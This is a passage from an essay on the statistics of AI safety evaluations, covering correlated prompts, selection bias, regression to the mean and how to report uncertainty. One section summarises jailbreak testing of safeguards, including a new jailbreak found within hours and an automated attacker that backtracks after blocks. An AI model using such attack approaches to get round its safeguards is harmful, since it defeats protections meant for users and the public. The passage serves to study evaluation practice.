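All of these corrections require the evaluator to decide which prompts belong together, and a correlation too weak to notice can matter a good deal when many prompts share it. Suppose four experts each wrote four of the 16 scenarios. Each conversation has a correlation of 0.3 with the nine others from its scenario, and suppose it also has a correlation of 0.05 with the 30 from the same expert's other scenarios. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.05 = 5.2, compared with 3.7 for the scenarios alone.

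Some sources of correlation affect the whole test. In Anthropic's influence operations test, one model played the user in all 160 conversations. If sharing that model gives every pair of conversations from different scenarios a correlation of 0.05, relative to conversations with users simulated in other ways, the variance grows by a factor of 11.2 and the standard error rises to 7.9 points. The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a test with only one user model, for the same reason that Qiu's bootstrap failed with a single repository.

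Grouping prompts unnecessarily causes the opposite error, an interval that is too wide. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into groups by subject and difficulty. When each test contained only some of the groups, the simple interval had 58% coverage and the widened one had 95%. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulties the same in every test, the simple interval had 99% coverage. The interval needs widening only for groups that would change if someone built the test again. An evaluator who always includes the same 16 policy areas in fixed proportions shouldn't treat them as a random sample of areas.

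Researchers can resample some levels of grouping and keep others fixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate software. It resamples scenarios within each application, then settings such as the state of the environment, then individual runs, but keeps the applications fixed. The resulting interval accounts for new scenarios in the same applications but not for new applications.

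Berk and Freedman distrust all such corrections. They advise researchers not to "rely on post hoc statistical adjustments to remove dependence", because the adjustments work only under restrictive assumptions of their own, and the results soon depend more on the model than on the data. They accept that simulations can show how sensitive a result is to dependence, provided the simulations reflect how the data were actually generated.

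A modeller can reply that the simple formula also assumes something about dependence, and that its assumption, independence, is usually the least believable one for ten conversations from one scenario. A better reply is to test the correction on new groups. Qiu's widened intervals passed such a test on GSM-Symbolic, where the pilot shared no original questions with the problems used to check coverage. This kind of test is close to the forecasting that Berk and Freedman recommend.

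But Qiu had a computer draw the templates at random from a pool, whereas Anthropic's policy experts chose their scenarios. Clustering replaces the assumption that the 160 conversations are a random sample with the assumption that the 16 scenarios are. The second assumption treats the test as providing less evidence, but it's no easier to justify, because no one has defined the population of influence operations that the scenarios represent.

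Widening an interval to allow for the groups also leaves the estimate at its centre unchanged. When Qiu gave every eligible SWE-bench repository an equal chance of selection regardless of size, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on the full benchmark. A wider interval is more likely to contain the right answer despite an error like that, but it doesn't remove the error.

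## How wrong can the interval be when prompts were selected rather than drawn?

An interval can be wide enough to account for the number of prompts and their grouping and still be centred on the wrong failure rate. This happens when how people chose the prompts is related to whether the model fails on them, which statisticians call selection bias. An engineer creates this bias on purpose by saving conversations that went wrong. It may also be unintentional, as when a policy expert writes whatever requests come to mind, and the measured rate may then be too high or too low.

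### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the size of the error. Take a population of N prompts from which people selected n, so that the selected share is f = n/N. Let Y be 1 for a prompt on which the model fails and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 for a selected prompt and 0 otherwise. The failure rate on the selected prompts is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true failure rate, which is the average of Y, gives

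error = [average of RY − (average of R)(average of Y)]/f.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation, r, times their two standard deviations. R has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y leaves

error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls r the data defect correlation. It is positive if people were more likely to select prompts that cause failures, and negative if they were less likely to. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of prompts, whether or not they were selected at random.

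Suppose a model fails on 1% of the 10 million prompts in a log, and a team selects 10,000 of them with a correlation of 0.005 between selection and failure. The fraction selected, f, is 0.001, so √((1 − f)/f) is 31.6. The standard deviation of failure, σ, is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.0995, or about 1.6 percentage points, so the team observes a failure rate of about 2.6%. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 2.9%, far above the true 1%. A random sample of 10,000 would have a standard error of 0.1 points. An error of 1.6 points is typical of a random sample of about 40 prompts.

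The team's correlation of only 0.005 means it was 2.6 times as likely to select a failing prompt as a passing one. In a random draw from this log, the correlation would typically be about 1/√(N − 1), or 0.0003. The team's correlation is 16 times as large, so its estimate is off by 16 standard errors.

Selecting more prompts with the same preference would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Meng considers a different case, in which the correlation stays the same as the set grows. The error then shrinks, but the standard error shrinks in proportion, so the error remains about 16 standard errors. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

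Smaller biases also reduce coverage. Suppose a model fails on 4% of user traffic, but the way the evaluator selects prompts produces sets with an average failure rate of 5%. If the results otherwise vary as in a random draw, the nominal 95% interval contains the 4% this often:

| Prompts | Standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.1 points | 85% |
| 1,600 | 0.54 points | 55% |
| 6,400 | 0.27 points | 4% |

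A small test partly protects its readers because its interval is wide enough to include many wrong centres.

When failures are rare, a selected set can also miss all of them even if the correlation between selection and failure is very weak. In the example of 10 million prompts, a random set of 10,000 would contain about 100 failures. If the team selected 10,000 prompts with no failures at all, the correlation would be only −0.003.

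The evaluator can't estimate r from the selected prompts alone, because R is 1 for all of them. If they could, they could also calculate the error and subtract it. To estimate r, they need some information about the unselected prompts.

The formula also requires a defined population. If the target is "harmful requests in general", nobody can say what the population size N is or how often the model fails on the unselected requests, so the bias has no definite value. Defining the population as whatever the prompts would be a random sample of, which Berk and Freedman criticise as circular, only assumes that there is no bias.

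### Very large surveys

The clearest measurements of selection bias come from surveys of quantities whose true values later became known. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The margins of error below are calculated from the survey sizes and the reported allowances for weighting.

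| Survey | Responses | Approximate 95% margin | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | ±0.2 points | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | ±0.7 points | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | ±3 points | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a week of the Facebook survey in April was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 responses. The smallest survey's interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official figure has errors too, but even if it were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still be 14 to 20 points too high.

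Facebook did draw people at random, but only from its active users, and not everyone it invited answered. Similarly, a developer that samples conversations only from users who allow it to use their data can't assume other users' conversations are similar.

The Facebook survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Meng's framework doesn't account for errors other than sampling bias. This is a fair objection to treating the whole 17 points as selection bias. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also includes measurement errors, such as those caused by question wording. In a safety test, a grader's mistakes would similarly be mixed with the effect of selection. But the objection does not justify the confidence interval, which allowed for neither kind of error.

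The two large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, so comparing waves of the same survey did not cancel its bias. Likewise, a set of prompts that gives the wrong failure rate for each of two models may also give the wrong difference between them.

Other surveys had similar problems. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures and found that 29 differed significantly. The median error was 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average, while one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14. But small surveys are not reliably more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small and medium-sized surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

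The pattern appears in election polls too. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large 2016 survey. With a correlation that size, 2.3 million responses would give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random responses. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) analysed a large poll from the 2024 election, state by state. The error in Trump's share was within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but was more than 10 standard errors in California and Texas, where the samples were largest.

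These surveys tried to be representative, but many safety tests deliberately favour difficult prompts, so their selection bias can be far larger. GPT-5.5's failure rate for harassment was 17.8% on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and 0.056% on ordinary traffic, which gives a rough idea of how large. If the benchmark prompts came from that traffic and both tests used the same grading, failing prompts would have been nearly 390 times as likely to be selected as others.

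### Rebuilt test sets

Another way to measure the effect of selection is to rebuild a test, following the original instructions as closely as possible. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for two standard image recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Existing classifiers scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet ones. The new ImageNet test has 10,000 images, so the usual 95% margin is less than one point.

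Recht and colleagues also showed how much the result depended on one step of the selection. They asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the object in its label. When they matched the new images to the old ones on the share of workers who said yes, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. When they chose the images with the highest share, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Both sets of images came from the same pool and could reasonably be described as "images like those in ImageNet".

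The classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on the new images, which gives some support for using a fixed test to compare models. Rankings of language models can be less stable. In 2024, Charlotte Siska and colleagues argued that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample from a real-world distribution, because the relevant distribution depends on how someone intends to use the model. They also found that models' results were correlated across prompts in ways that chance didn't explain, and that accounting for these correlations could change the ranking on major benchmarks.

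### The changed scores for Claude Fable 5

Published safety scores can also change by much more than their margins of error. In Anthropic's system card of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 98.51% (± 0.14%) on claude.ai. Anthropic reported the same figure in July, but in September it reported 99.54% (± 0.07%) for the same model. The failure rate fell by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. The score rose by 1.03 points, but the margin of error for the difference is only 0.16 points if the "±" figures are 95% margins and the two runs are independent.

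Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on claude.ai in September. That looks like a clear improvement over Fable 5's June score, but it is no different from Fable 5's September score.

Anthropic attributes changes in older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates", without saying what it updated for Fable 5. If it changed the prompts, the difference between Fable 5's two scores would be an example of how much the selection of prompts matters. But the difference could also come from the system prompt or the safeguards around the model, which affect scores on claude.ai too. In June, Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on. These detect certain risky subjects and pass the conversation to another model, so some of the answers counted as Fable 5's may have come from Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic said its tests ran without the extra safeguards it applies in production.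 If that includes the new Fable 5 run, the two scores are for different systems.

The system prompt may have changed too. Anthropic warned in June that it updates system prompts on a different schedule from its models and called the Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot". In July, it said it had updated the claude.ai system prompt before releasing Claude Opus 5, to improve answers about self-harm and eating disorders. Fable 5 may not have received the new instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for each model. Outsiders can therefore check for changes, but they would need to know which version Anthropic used in each test.

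Fable 5's score without a system prompt was 96.94% (± 0.21%) in all three cards. Anthropic may have reprinted the old result, since the model's answers vary from run to run and a new run would probably not give exactly the same rate and margin. If so, the matching scores aren't evidence that the prompts stayed the same and only the product changed.

The refusal rates are a weak clue. Fable 5's refusal rate at claude.ai rose from 0.49% to 0.59% on harmless questions, and from 0.12% to 0.45% on harmless questions about child safety. A more cautious system prompt would tend to increase both harmless responses and unnecessary refusals, but both increases in the refusal rate are small enough to be chance. A reader can conclude only that neither "±" covered whatever changed between June and September.

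Anthropic changed the prompts for at least one update. Before the June card, it replaced its prompts about violence with a set that focuses less on justifications for violence and more on planning, such as choosing weapons and avoiding detection. Claude Opus 4.8 came out before this change, so comparing the score in its own card with a later one would help show the effect. The June and July cards both came after the change, so comparing them doesn't show it. Both give Opus 4.8 harmless rates of 97.46% without a system prompt and 98.79% on claude.ai.

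If violence accounts for one sixteenth of the prompts, and a model's failure rate on them rises from 2% to 10% because the new violence prompts are harder, its overall failure rate rises by 0.5 points. That is more than twice the margin on Fable 5's score without a system prompt, even though the model and the other 15 policy areas are unchanged.

### Prompts saved from earlier failures

Building a test from prompts on which an existing model failed can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't.

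Suppose a log has 1,000 prompts. The old model fails half the time on 30 of them and never on the rest. In one run, it fails on about 15 prompts, and an engineer saves those as a test, so its failure rate on the test starts at 100%. If the developer runs the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 7 or 8. The model hasn't improved. Its failure rate falls because the engineer saved only prompts on which it happened to fail the first time. It will also fail on about 7 or 8 of the prompts that nobody saved, so the total across the log is still about 15.

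Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer who compared a new model's second-run result with the old model's first-run result would wrongly conclude that the new model had halved the failure rate, even if the two models were identical. Running both models afresh on the saved prompts would correct this mistake.

Fresh runs don't correct for differences between the models, though. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and each fails on 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in a log. Both fail on 600 of the same prompts, and each fails on 400 that the other passes. If the engineer saves the old model's failures as the test set, the old model fails on 100% of them and the new one on 60%, although both fail on 1% of the log. Saving the new model's failures instead would swap the two test results.

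The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also draw on earlier failures, so a new model's better score on them may reflect real progress, regression to the mean, or both. A significance test on the difference can't separate the two, because the way OpenAI selected the prompts favors the new model, and using more prompts wouldn't remove that advantage. Comparing two models that weren't used in the selection is fairer, although one may still resemble the models that were.

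Regression to the mean may also explain much of the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues estimated each image's quality from the answers of a few crowd workers, so some images scored high by chance. As a result, the new images were somewhat harder than the old ones they appeared to match. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

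### Users who search for failures

So far, the target has been an average over prompts, such as those in a week of user traffic. That average is a poor guide to what happens when a user is trying to make the model fail, because such a user chooses each prompt based on what has already worked.

Two models can each fail on 1% of harmful requests in different ways. Model A has a 1% chance of failing each time it receives any harmful request, while model B always fails on 1% of these requests and never on the rest. A test that collects one answer per prompt would give both the same failure rate and the same interval. But a user who sends model A the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Repeating a request to model B doesn't help, because the result is the same each time. A user who rewords the request may eventually find a version that works on model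 B, and can then reuse it or share it.

If a prompt that makes the model fail spreads, it can quickly account for most failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.056% of ordinary traffic, and then a prompt that always causes a failure grows to 1% of all traffic. The overall failure rate rises to about 1.06%, nearly 19 times the old rate. An interval computed from even a perfect random sample of the earlier traffic would not include the new rate.

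Tests of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards show that fixed prompts and active searching can give very different results. According to Anthropic, one outside partner found that the model complied with 0% of harmful single-turn requests about subjects such as planning attacks and developing exploits, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Yet within a few hours of getting access, the UK AI Security Institute developed a new jailbreak that got the model to answer single-turn requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The two teams may have used different requests, so their results don't contradict each other. But applying the rule of three to the 0% would give an upper limit that was irrelevant to a skilled attacker.

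In a public competition on similar safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found only two jailbreaks, each for a single task. The success rate per attempt, about two in 100,000, depends on how many unskilled attempts people made, and a thousand more of them would lower it without making the safeguards any stronger. Anthropic also notes that participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

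An evaluator can instead measure how often a specified attacker succeeds within a specified budget. Anthropic built an automated attacker that can take up to 400 turns and go back when the safeguards block it. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. For its September card, Anthropic revised the tasks and ran the attacker eight times per model, partly to get tighter error bars. Those error bars can be justified because Anthropic can repeat the attacker's runs. But they apply only to that attacker on those tasks, and a better attacker could succeed much more often.

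### What the remedies assume

Statisticians have several ways to correct for selection bias or limit its effect. All of them need a defined population, such as last month's traffic, and they replace the random draw with assumptions about the untested prompts.

#### Reweighting

An evaluator who knows how common each type of request is in real traffic can weight each type's failure rate by its share of that traffic. This matters when one type has a large effect on the total. Anthropic says that requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap of almost two points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 when neither had a system prompt, so the gap in real use would depend heavily on how often people ask about illegal drugs.

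As in the earlier example of weapons and harassment requests, reweighting removes the bias only if, within each type, the model fails as often on the selected prompts as on the unselected ones. Every type that occurs in traffic must also appear in the test.

The vaccination surveys show that weighting can leave large errors. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points, which explains part of its error. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the main variables in Facebook's weights. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey from the same period. The way Axios–Ipsos recruited people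 evidently mattered more than its weights.

Meng extends the identity to weighted averages. If C is the standard deviation of the weights of the selected prompts divided by their mean, the error becomes

error = r′ × √((1 − f + C²)/f) × σ,

where r′ is the correlation that remains after weighting. In the example of 10,000 prompts out of 10 million, suppose weighting reduces the correlation from 0.005 to 0.002 and C is 1. The error falls from 1.6 to 0.9 points, and the set is worth about 125 random prompts instead of 40. This is a real improvement, but 400 prompts drawn at random would have a standard error of only 0.5 points.

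#### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can avoid assumptions about the untested prompts by calculating the failure rate twice, once as if the model failed on all of them and once as if it failed on none. This approach is associated with the economist Charles Manski. In the same example, the team found about 257 failures in 10,000 prompts, so the failure rate of the whole log is between 0.003% and 99.9%. This range must contain the true rate if the model's answers are repeatable and the grading is correct, but it's too wide to be useful for any decision.

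The range becomes narrower if the evaluator is willing to limit how strong the selection was. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. If people were k times as likely to select a failing prompt as any other, the odds in the selected set are k times the odds in the population. The evaluator can therefore divide and multiply the observed odds by the largest k they consider plausible. For an observed rate of 2.57%, this gives:

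| Largest plausible preference, in either direction | Range for the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3% to 5.0% |
| 3 times | 0.9% to 7.3% |
| 10 times | 0.3% to 21% |

The true rate in the example is 1%, and people actually favoured failing prompts by a factor of 2.6, so the first range misses the true rate and the other two contain it. These ranges leave out chance error, which would widen them slightly. If the evaluator also knows that people favoured failing prompts, the observed 2.57% becomes the upper limit, as in the earlier argument about deliberately difficult tests.

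The evaluator can't determine from the test results which row to use. A limit of 3 might be reasonable for prompts from experts who tried to write typical requests, but it would be far too low for a collection of saved failures, where the preference may be in the hundreds.

#### Sensitivity analysis based on past tests

The table is a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion changes with an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Its weakness is that the evaluator has to guess which values of k are plausible. Meng suggests learning from earlier cases where the true value later became known, for example by using the correlations from one election to form a prior for the next. A developer could do this if it had tested an earlier model on both a selected set and a random sample of traffic.

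Suppose a developer found that prompts its current model failed on were 390 times as likely as other prompts to be in its difficult set, and its next model fails on 12% of that set. Dividing the odds of failure by 390 predicts a failure rate of about 0.035% in traffic. This assumes that the selected prompts are as much harder than ordinary ones for the next model as they were for the current one. If the developer trained the next model on cases like the selected ones, the model may have improved much more on those than on ordinary prompts, and the true rate would be higher than predicted.

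OpenAI uses a simpler version of this method in a test of whether GPT-5.4's answers differ in harmful ways between users with typically male and typically female names. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI says it made them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured rate by 10 to estimate the rate in ordinary use. In its description of the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether a factor of 10 is still right for GPT-5.4. If the correct factor were 5 or 20, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of two, and an interval calculated from 600 prompts would not account for that error.

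Past selection effects are not always a reliable guide to current ones. In the American vaccination surveys, the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the two larger surveys grew during the first months of 2021, so a correction based on January would have been too small in May. Bradley and colleagues note that this correlation can change as different people get vaccinated, even if people's habits of answering surveys stay the same. In Germany, seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated vaccination, while most of the later ones overestimated it. A set of safety prompts can likewise become easier or harder relative to real traffic, even if the developer never edits it, because models and their users change.

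## What should evaluators report when the prompts were not sampled?

Opinion pollsters have faced this question since they began polling online. Many online polls use panels of volunteers rather than people drawn from a list with known probabilities. Some pollsters who used such panels replaced the margin of error with a "credibility interval", their name for a credible interval. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) responded with a public statement in October 2012.

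AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) explains that a margin of error depends on how the pollster drew the sample, while a credibility interval depends on the statistical model the pollster chose. Suppose a poll of volunteers gives Mitt Romney a favourable rating of 47%, with a 95% credibility interval of plus or minus 3 points. The pollster is claiming a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 44% and 50%, if the model linking the volunteers to the voters is valid. AAPOR called the interval a "genuine attempt" to express uncertainty, but told the public not to rely on it as they would on a margin of error, because there is no easy way to validate the model.

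The statement also includes a concession that is the best argument in the pollsters' defence. Even polls that start from a random sample depend on assumptions, since many people refuse to answer and others were never on the list. Pollsters adjust for these gaps, but the margin of error does not reflect how well the adjustment works.

Pollsters also had a commercial reason to report credibility intervals. SurveyUSA (2017), which had used random samples for 25 years, noted when explaining its switch that journalists were used to seeing a margin of error. Researchscape, another polling company, admits that it publishes credibility intervals because its customers expect some estimate of validity. It always makes them wider than the usual margin of error because, it says, no research suggests that volunteers give more accurate results than a random sample of the same size. This avoids claiming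 more precision than a random sample would give, but it doesn't establish how much wider the interval should be. The Facebook vaccination survey had a margin of about 0.2 points but was off by 17 points, so even a margin ten times as wide would have missed the official figure.

An AAPOR task force reviewed the evidence the following year in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013). It accepted that pollsters can generalise from volunteers if they have a theoretical basis for doing so and state their assumptions, and said they have a heavier duty to explain their methods than pollsters who sample at random. It welcomed the credibility interval but wanted more validation.

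Baker and colleagues found that election polls using volunteer samples had often been accurate, but the evidence on other subjects was less clear. Pollsters can regularly check their models against election results, though past accuracy doesn't guarantee future accuracy. The magazine *Literary Digest* correctly predicted the winner of every US presidential election from 1920 to 1932, then predicted the wrong winner in 1936 from 2.3 million returned ballots. On other subjects, the independent figure used to check a survey may itself be unreliable. At least four US government surveys with high response rates estimate how many people lack health insurance, and their results differ by far more than sampling error. Safety evaluators seldom have an independent figure to check against unless they measure failures in real traffic after release.

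### The pollsters' current rules

In 2015, AAPOR changed its code of ethics to allow measures of precision for non-random samples if the pollster describes the model, how they validated its assumptions and how they calculated the measure. AAPOR (2016) published sample wording for several methods. In each example, the pollster states the assumption that the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased, then either links to an analysis that compares the survey with known figures or says that "No analysis was conducted to validate that assertion." AAPOR observed that such checks were quite rare, even for random samples. It also allowed pollsters to give no measure of precision.

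The 2021 code, reproduced in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, kept the condition but did not require pollsters who left out the margin to give any explanation. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended by members in June, does. Pollsters who give no measure of precision must now say so, say that the sample was not random, and explain how this may affect inference. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026) justified stricter disclosure generally on the grounds that readers should not have to infer what researchers did and did not do.

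AAPOR applies the code to polls of people and also to studies of news articles and social media posts, which are more like test prompts than people are. In these studies, researchers must state their rules for including or excluding items, describe any sampling, and say explicitly if they analysed the whole population. An evaluator could apply these requirements to a prompt set almost unchanged.

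Some news organisations are stricter. ABC News' *Polling Methodology Standards*, for example, require a random sample in nearly all cases. Pollsters have never fully agreed on whether a confidence interval is justified for a volunteer poll, but their association specifies what they must disclose if they publish one.

### Official advice to AI evaluators

NIST AI 800-3, NIST's guidance on statistical models, likewise asks evaluators to adopt an explicit model, disclose its assumptions, and say whether their figure is about the benchmark's own questions or about similar ones. It notes that evaluators often want to treat the questions as representative so they can make broader statements, and it considers the wider target reasonable for that purpose. But wanting to make broader statements is not evidence that the questions are representative. AAPOR's rule is stricter because pollsters must also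 describe how they validated their assumptions.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 as separate guidance on running and reporting automated benchmarks, and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's advice on uncertainty lists two sources of variation that add together, the randomness in a model's answers and the "hypothetical sampling of test items". The draft also warns that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can shift the results randomly or systematically.

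"Hypothetical" accurately describes this second source. But if an evaluator adds the two variances and reports one interval, readers can't tell how much of its width comes from a process anyone could repeat and how much from an imagined draw. Reporting the two parts separately would solve this. The Princeton University researchers want them separated because an AI agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks on each run, and a single average can't distinguish the two agents.

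In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. The document's one sentence on uncertainty recommends "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but it gives no guidance on which of these suits which claim.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to look into how a benchmark was built and to inspect its items where possible. It says more diverse items support broader inferences. Diversity helps because a shared quirk is then less likely to affect every item, but a diverse set can still be much harder than real use. The Network tells evaluators to use a representative sample of answers when they check an automatic grader against human judgement. It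 doesn't ask for a representative sample of prompts, although it does want test conditions to reflect real use as far as is practical.

The document also leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards (including refusal tests), and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most failure rates in a system card fall into one of these categories.

### What each kind of figure supports

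Suppose a model fails on 15 of 1,000 prompts that experts wrote, with one answer to each. An evaluator could report this in several ways:

| Figure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rate alone | 1.5% | The model failed on 15 of these prompts on this occasion |
| Confidence interval for repeated runs | 0.9% to 2.5% | The model's long-run failure rate on these prompts is in this range |
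| Confidence interval under a sampling assumption | 0.9% to 2.5% | The failure rate in a named population is in this range, if the prompts were independent random draws from it |
| Credible interval with a 10% doubt about relevance | 0.9% to 75% | In this evaluator's opinion, the failure rate in use is in this range |
| Result on a second set by other writers | 3.1% (invented) | The rate changed by this much when other people wrote the prompts |

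The two confidence intervals are the same Wilson interval, but they support different claims. With one answer per prompt, the interval for repeated runs is probably wider than necessary, and more runs would narrow it.

An interval that assumes the prompts were sampled may need to be wider if some prompts are related. If the experts wrote 100 scenarios in ten versions each, and failures within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.74 percentage points. The interval for repeated runs doesn't need this adjustment. Evaluators who report the interval that assumes sampling should name the population, say how they handled related prompts, and report any check of the assumption. If they didn't check it, they can use AAPOR's sentence.

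The credible interval uses the uniform prior and the 10% doubt from the earlier example of a test without failures. Without that doubt, the credible interval would also be 0.9% to 2.5%. If the evaluator instead thinks there is a 10% chance that users' prompts fail ten times as often as the experts' prompts, the interval is 0.9% to 18%. Readers need to know the prior and the doubt to interpret any of these intervals, so the evaluator has to report both beside the interval.

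A developer who wants a record of how a model did on a list of known problems needs only the failure rate. Including the result for each prompt makes the record more useful, because readers can then calculate separate rates for the types of request they care about.

### Repeating the test with new prompts

A second set of prompts can show directly how much the failure rate depends on who wrote them. Berk and Freedman prefer this to calculation. They point out that a random sample lets an investigator extrapolate without bias and estimate from the data how much another sample would differ. An investigator who merely assumes that a convenience sample is like a random one hopes to get these benefits without the hard work of drawing a random sample. In their view, investigators probably can't predict how a study's results would change without repeating the study.

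Suppose a second team follows the same written brief without seeing the first set, and the model fails on 31 of its 1,000 prompts. That rate of 3.1% is outside the first set's interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, but this alone is weak evidence of a real difference because the second rate has chance error too. If both sets were random samples of the same size from one population, the second rate would still fall outside the first interval about one time in six. A better test compares the gap between the rates with its standard error, which is 0.67 points if the prompts are independent draws. The gap of 1.6 points is 2.4 standard errors, so the second team probably wrote harder prompts. Prompts described as "expert-written requests" can therefore give a failure rate of 1.5% or 3.1%, and the first set alone could not have shown this.

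Testing on held-out items can't show whether a result would replicate. Berk and Freedman make this point about splitting a dataset in general, since both parts come from one study. In a benchmark, the people who wrote the held-out prompts also wrote the rest, with the same habits and blind spots. Holding items out does keep evaluators from tuning their method to the items they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside 20% to 30% of a benchmark for the final score and using the rest to adjust prompts and settings.

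Separate teams may share blind spots as well. Berk and Freedman note that researchers in a field have similar training, read the same papers and talk to one another, so their studies are not independent. Two teams of safety testers who learned from the same published jailbreaks could get nearly the same failure rate and both overlook what users do. Disagreement between teams is therefore more informative than agreement. As with graders, it makes sense to publish each team's rate instead of an average with a "±".

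Adding a second team need not double the cost of expert-written prompts, because the evaluator can split the work, with each team writing 500. At a failure rate near 1.5%, the difference between the teams would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so only a gap of more than about 1.5 points could be distinguished from chance. This design would miss moderate differences between teams, but it would detect effects as large as those on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

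### How readers interpret error bars

Leaving out an interval can make a small difference look real. If two models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts and one fails on 15 while the other fails on 20, a reader may conclude that the second model fails a third more often. The difference is only 0.5 percentage points, and with one run each, chance in the answers alone could give it a standard error of up to 0.6 points. Many AI researchers do not check for this. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test.

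If evaluators do print an interval, readers may take it for the total uncertainty. This problem persists in polling. AAPOR admits in *Building trust through more realistic expectations* that the margin of error is usually too small and makes polls look more precise than they are. Repeating the warning may not help much. Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020) reports that a week after that year's US election, the polling editor Ariel Edwards-Levy wondered how much more loudly it was possible to "scream about uncertainty".

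Ian Arawjo, who wrote the article on confidence intervals, describes a 2014 study in which Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher found more specific mistakes in how people read error bars on bar charts. Viewers treated values inside the coloured bar as more likely than values just above it, although the error bar extends equally far in both directions. They also treated every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as ruled out. Viewers drew more accurate conclusions from charts that faded gradually beyond the 95% interval.

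Readers can also be too cautious when they compare two intervals. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the estimates are 2 × 1.96 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of either estimate, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. This gives a significance level of about 0.006, the figure that Arawjo quotes. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore report an interval for the difference.

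These findings are about how people read chance error. A faded bar doesn't show that the experts may have written unusually hard prompts, so the evaluator has to explain that in words, preferably next to the number. AAPOR now expects pollsters to make a reasonable effort to disclose such information where readers can find it without following several links.

Evaluators should still report the interval for repeated runs, because it helps readers dismiss trivial differences. Its label should state what the interval applies to, such as "95% confidence interval for these 1,000 requests, if run again". If the label is only "±0.8 points", readers are more likely to apply the figure to all harmful requests.

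### A sample report

A full report of the 15 failures, with invented details, could read:

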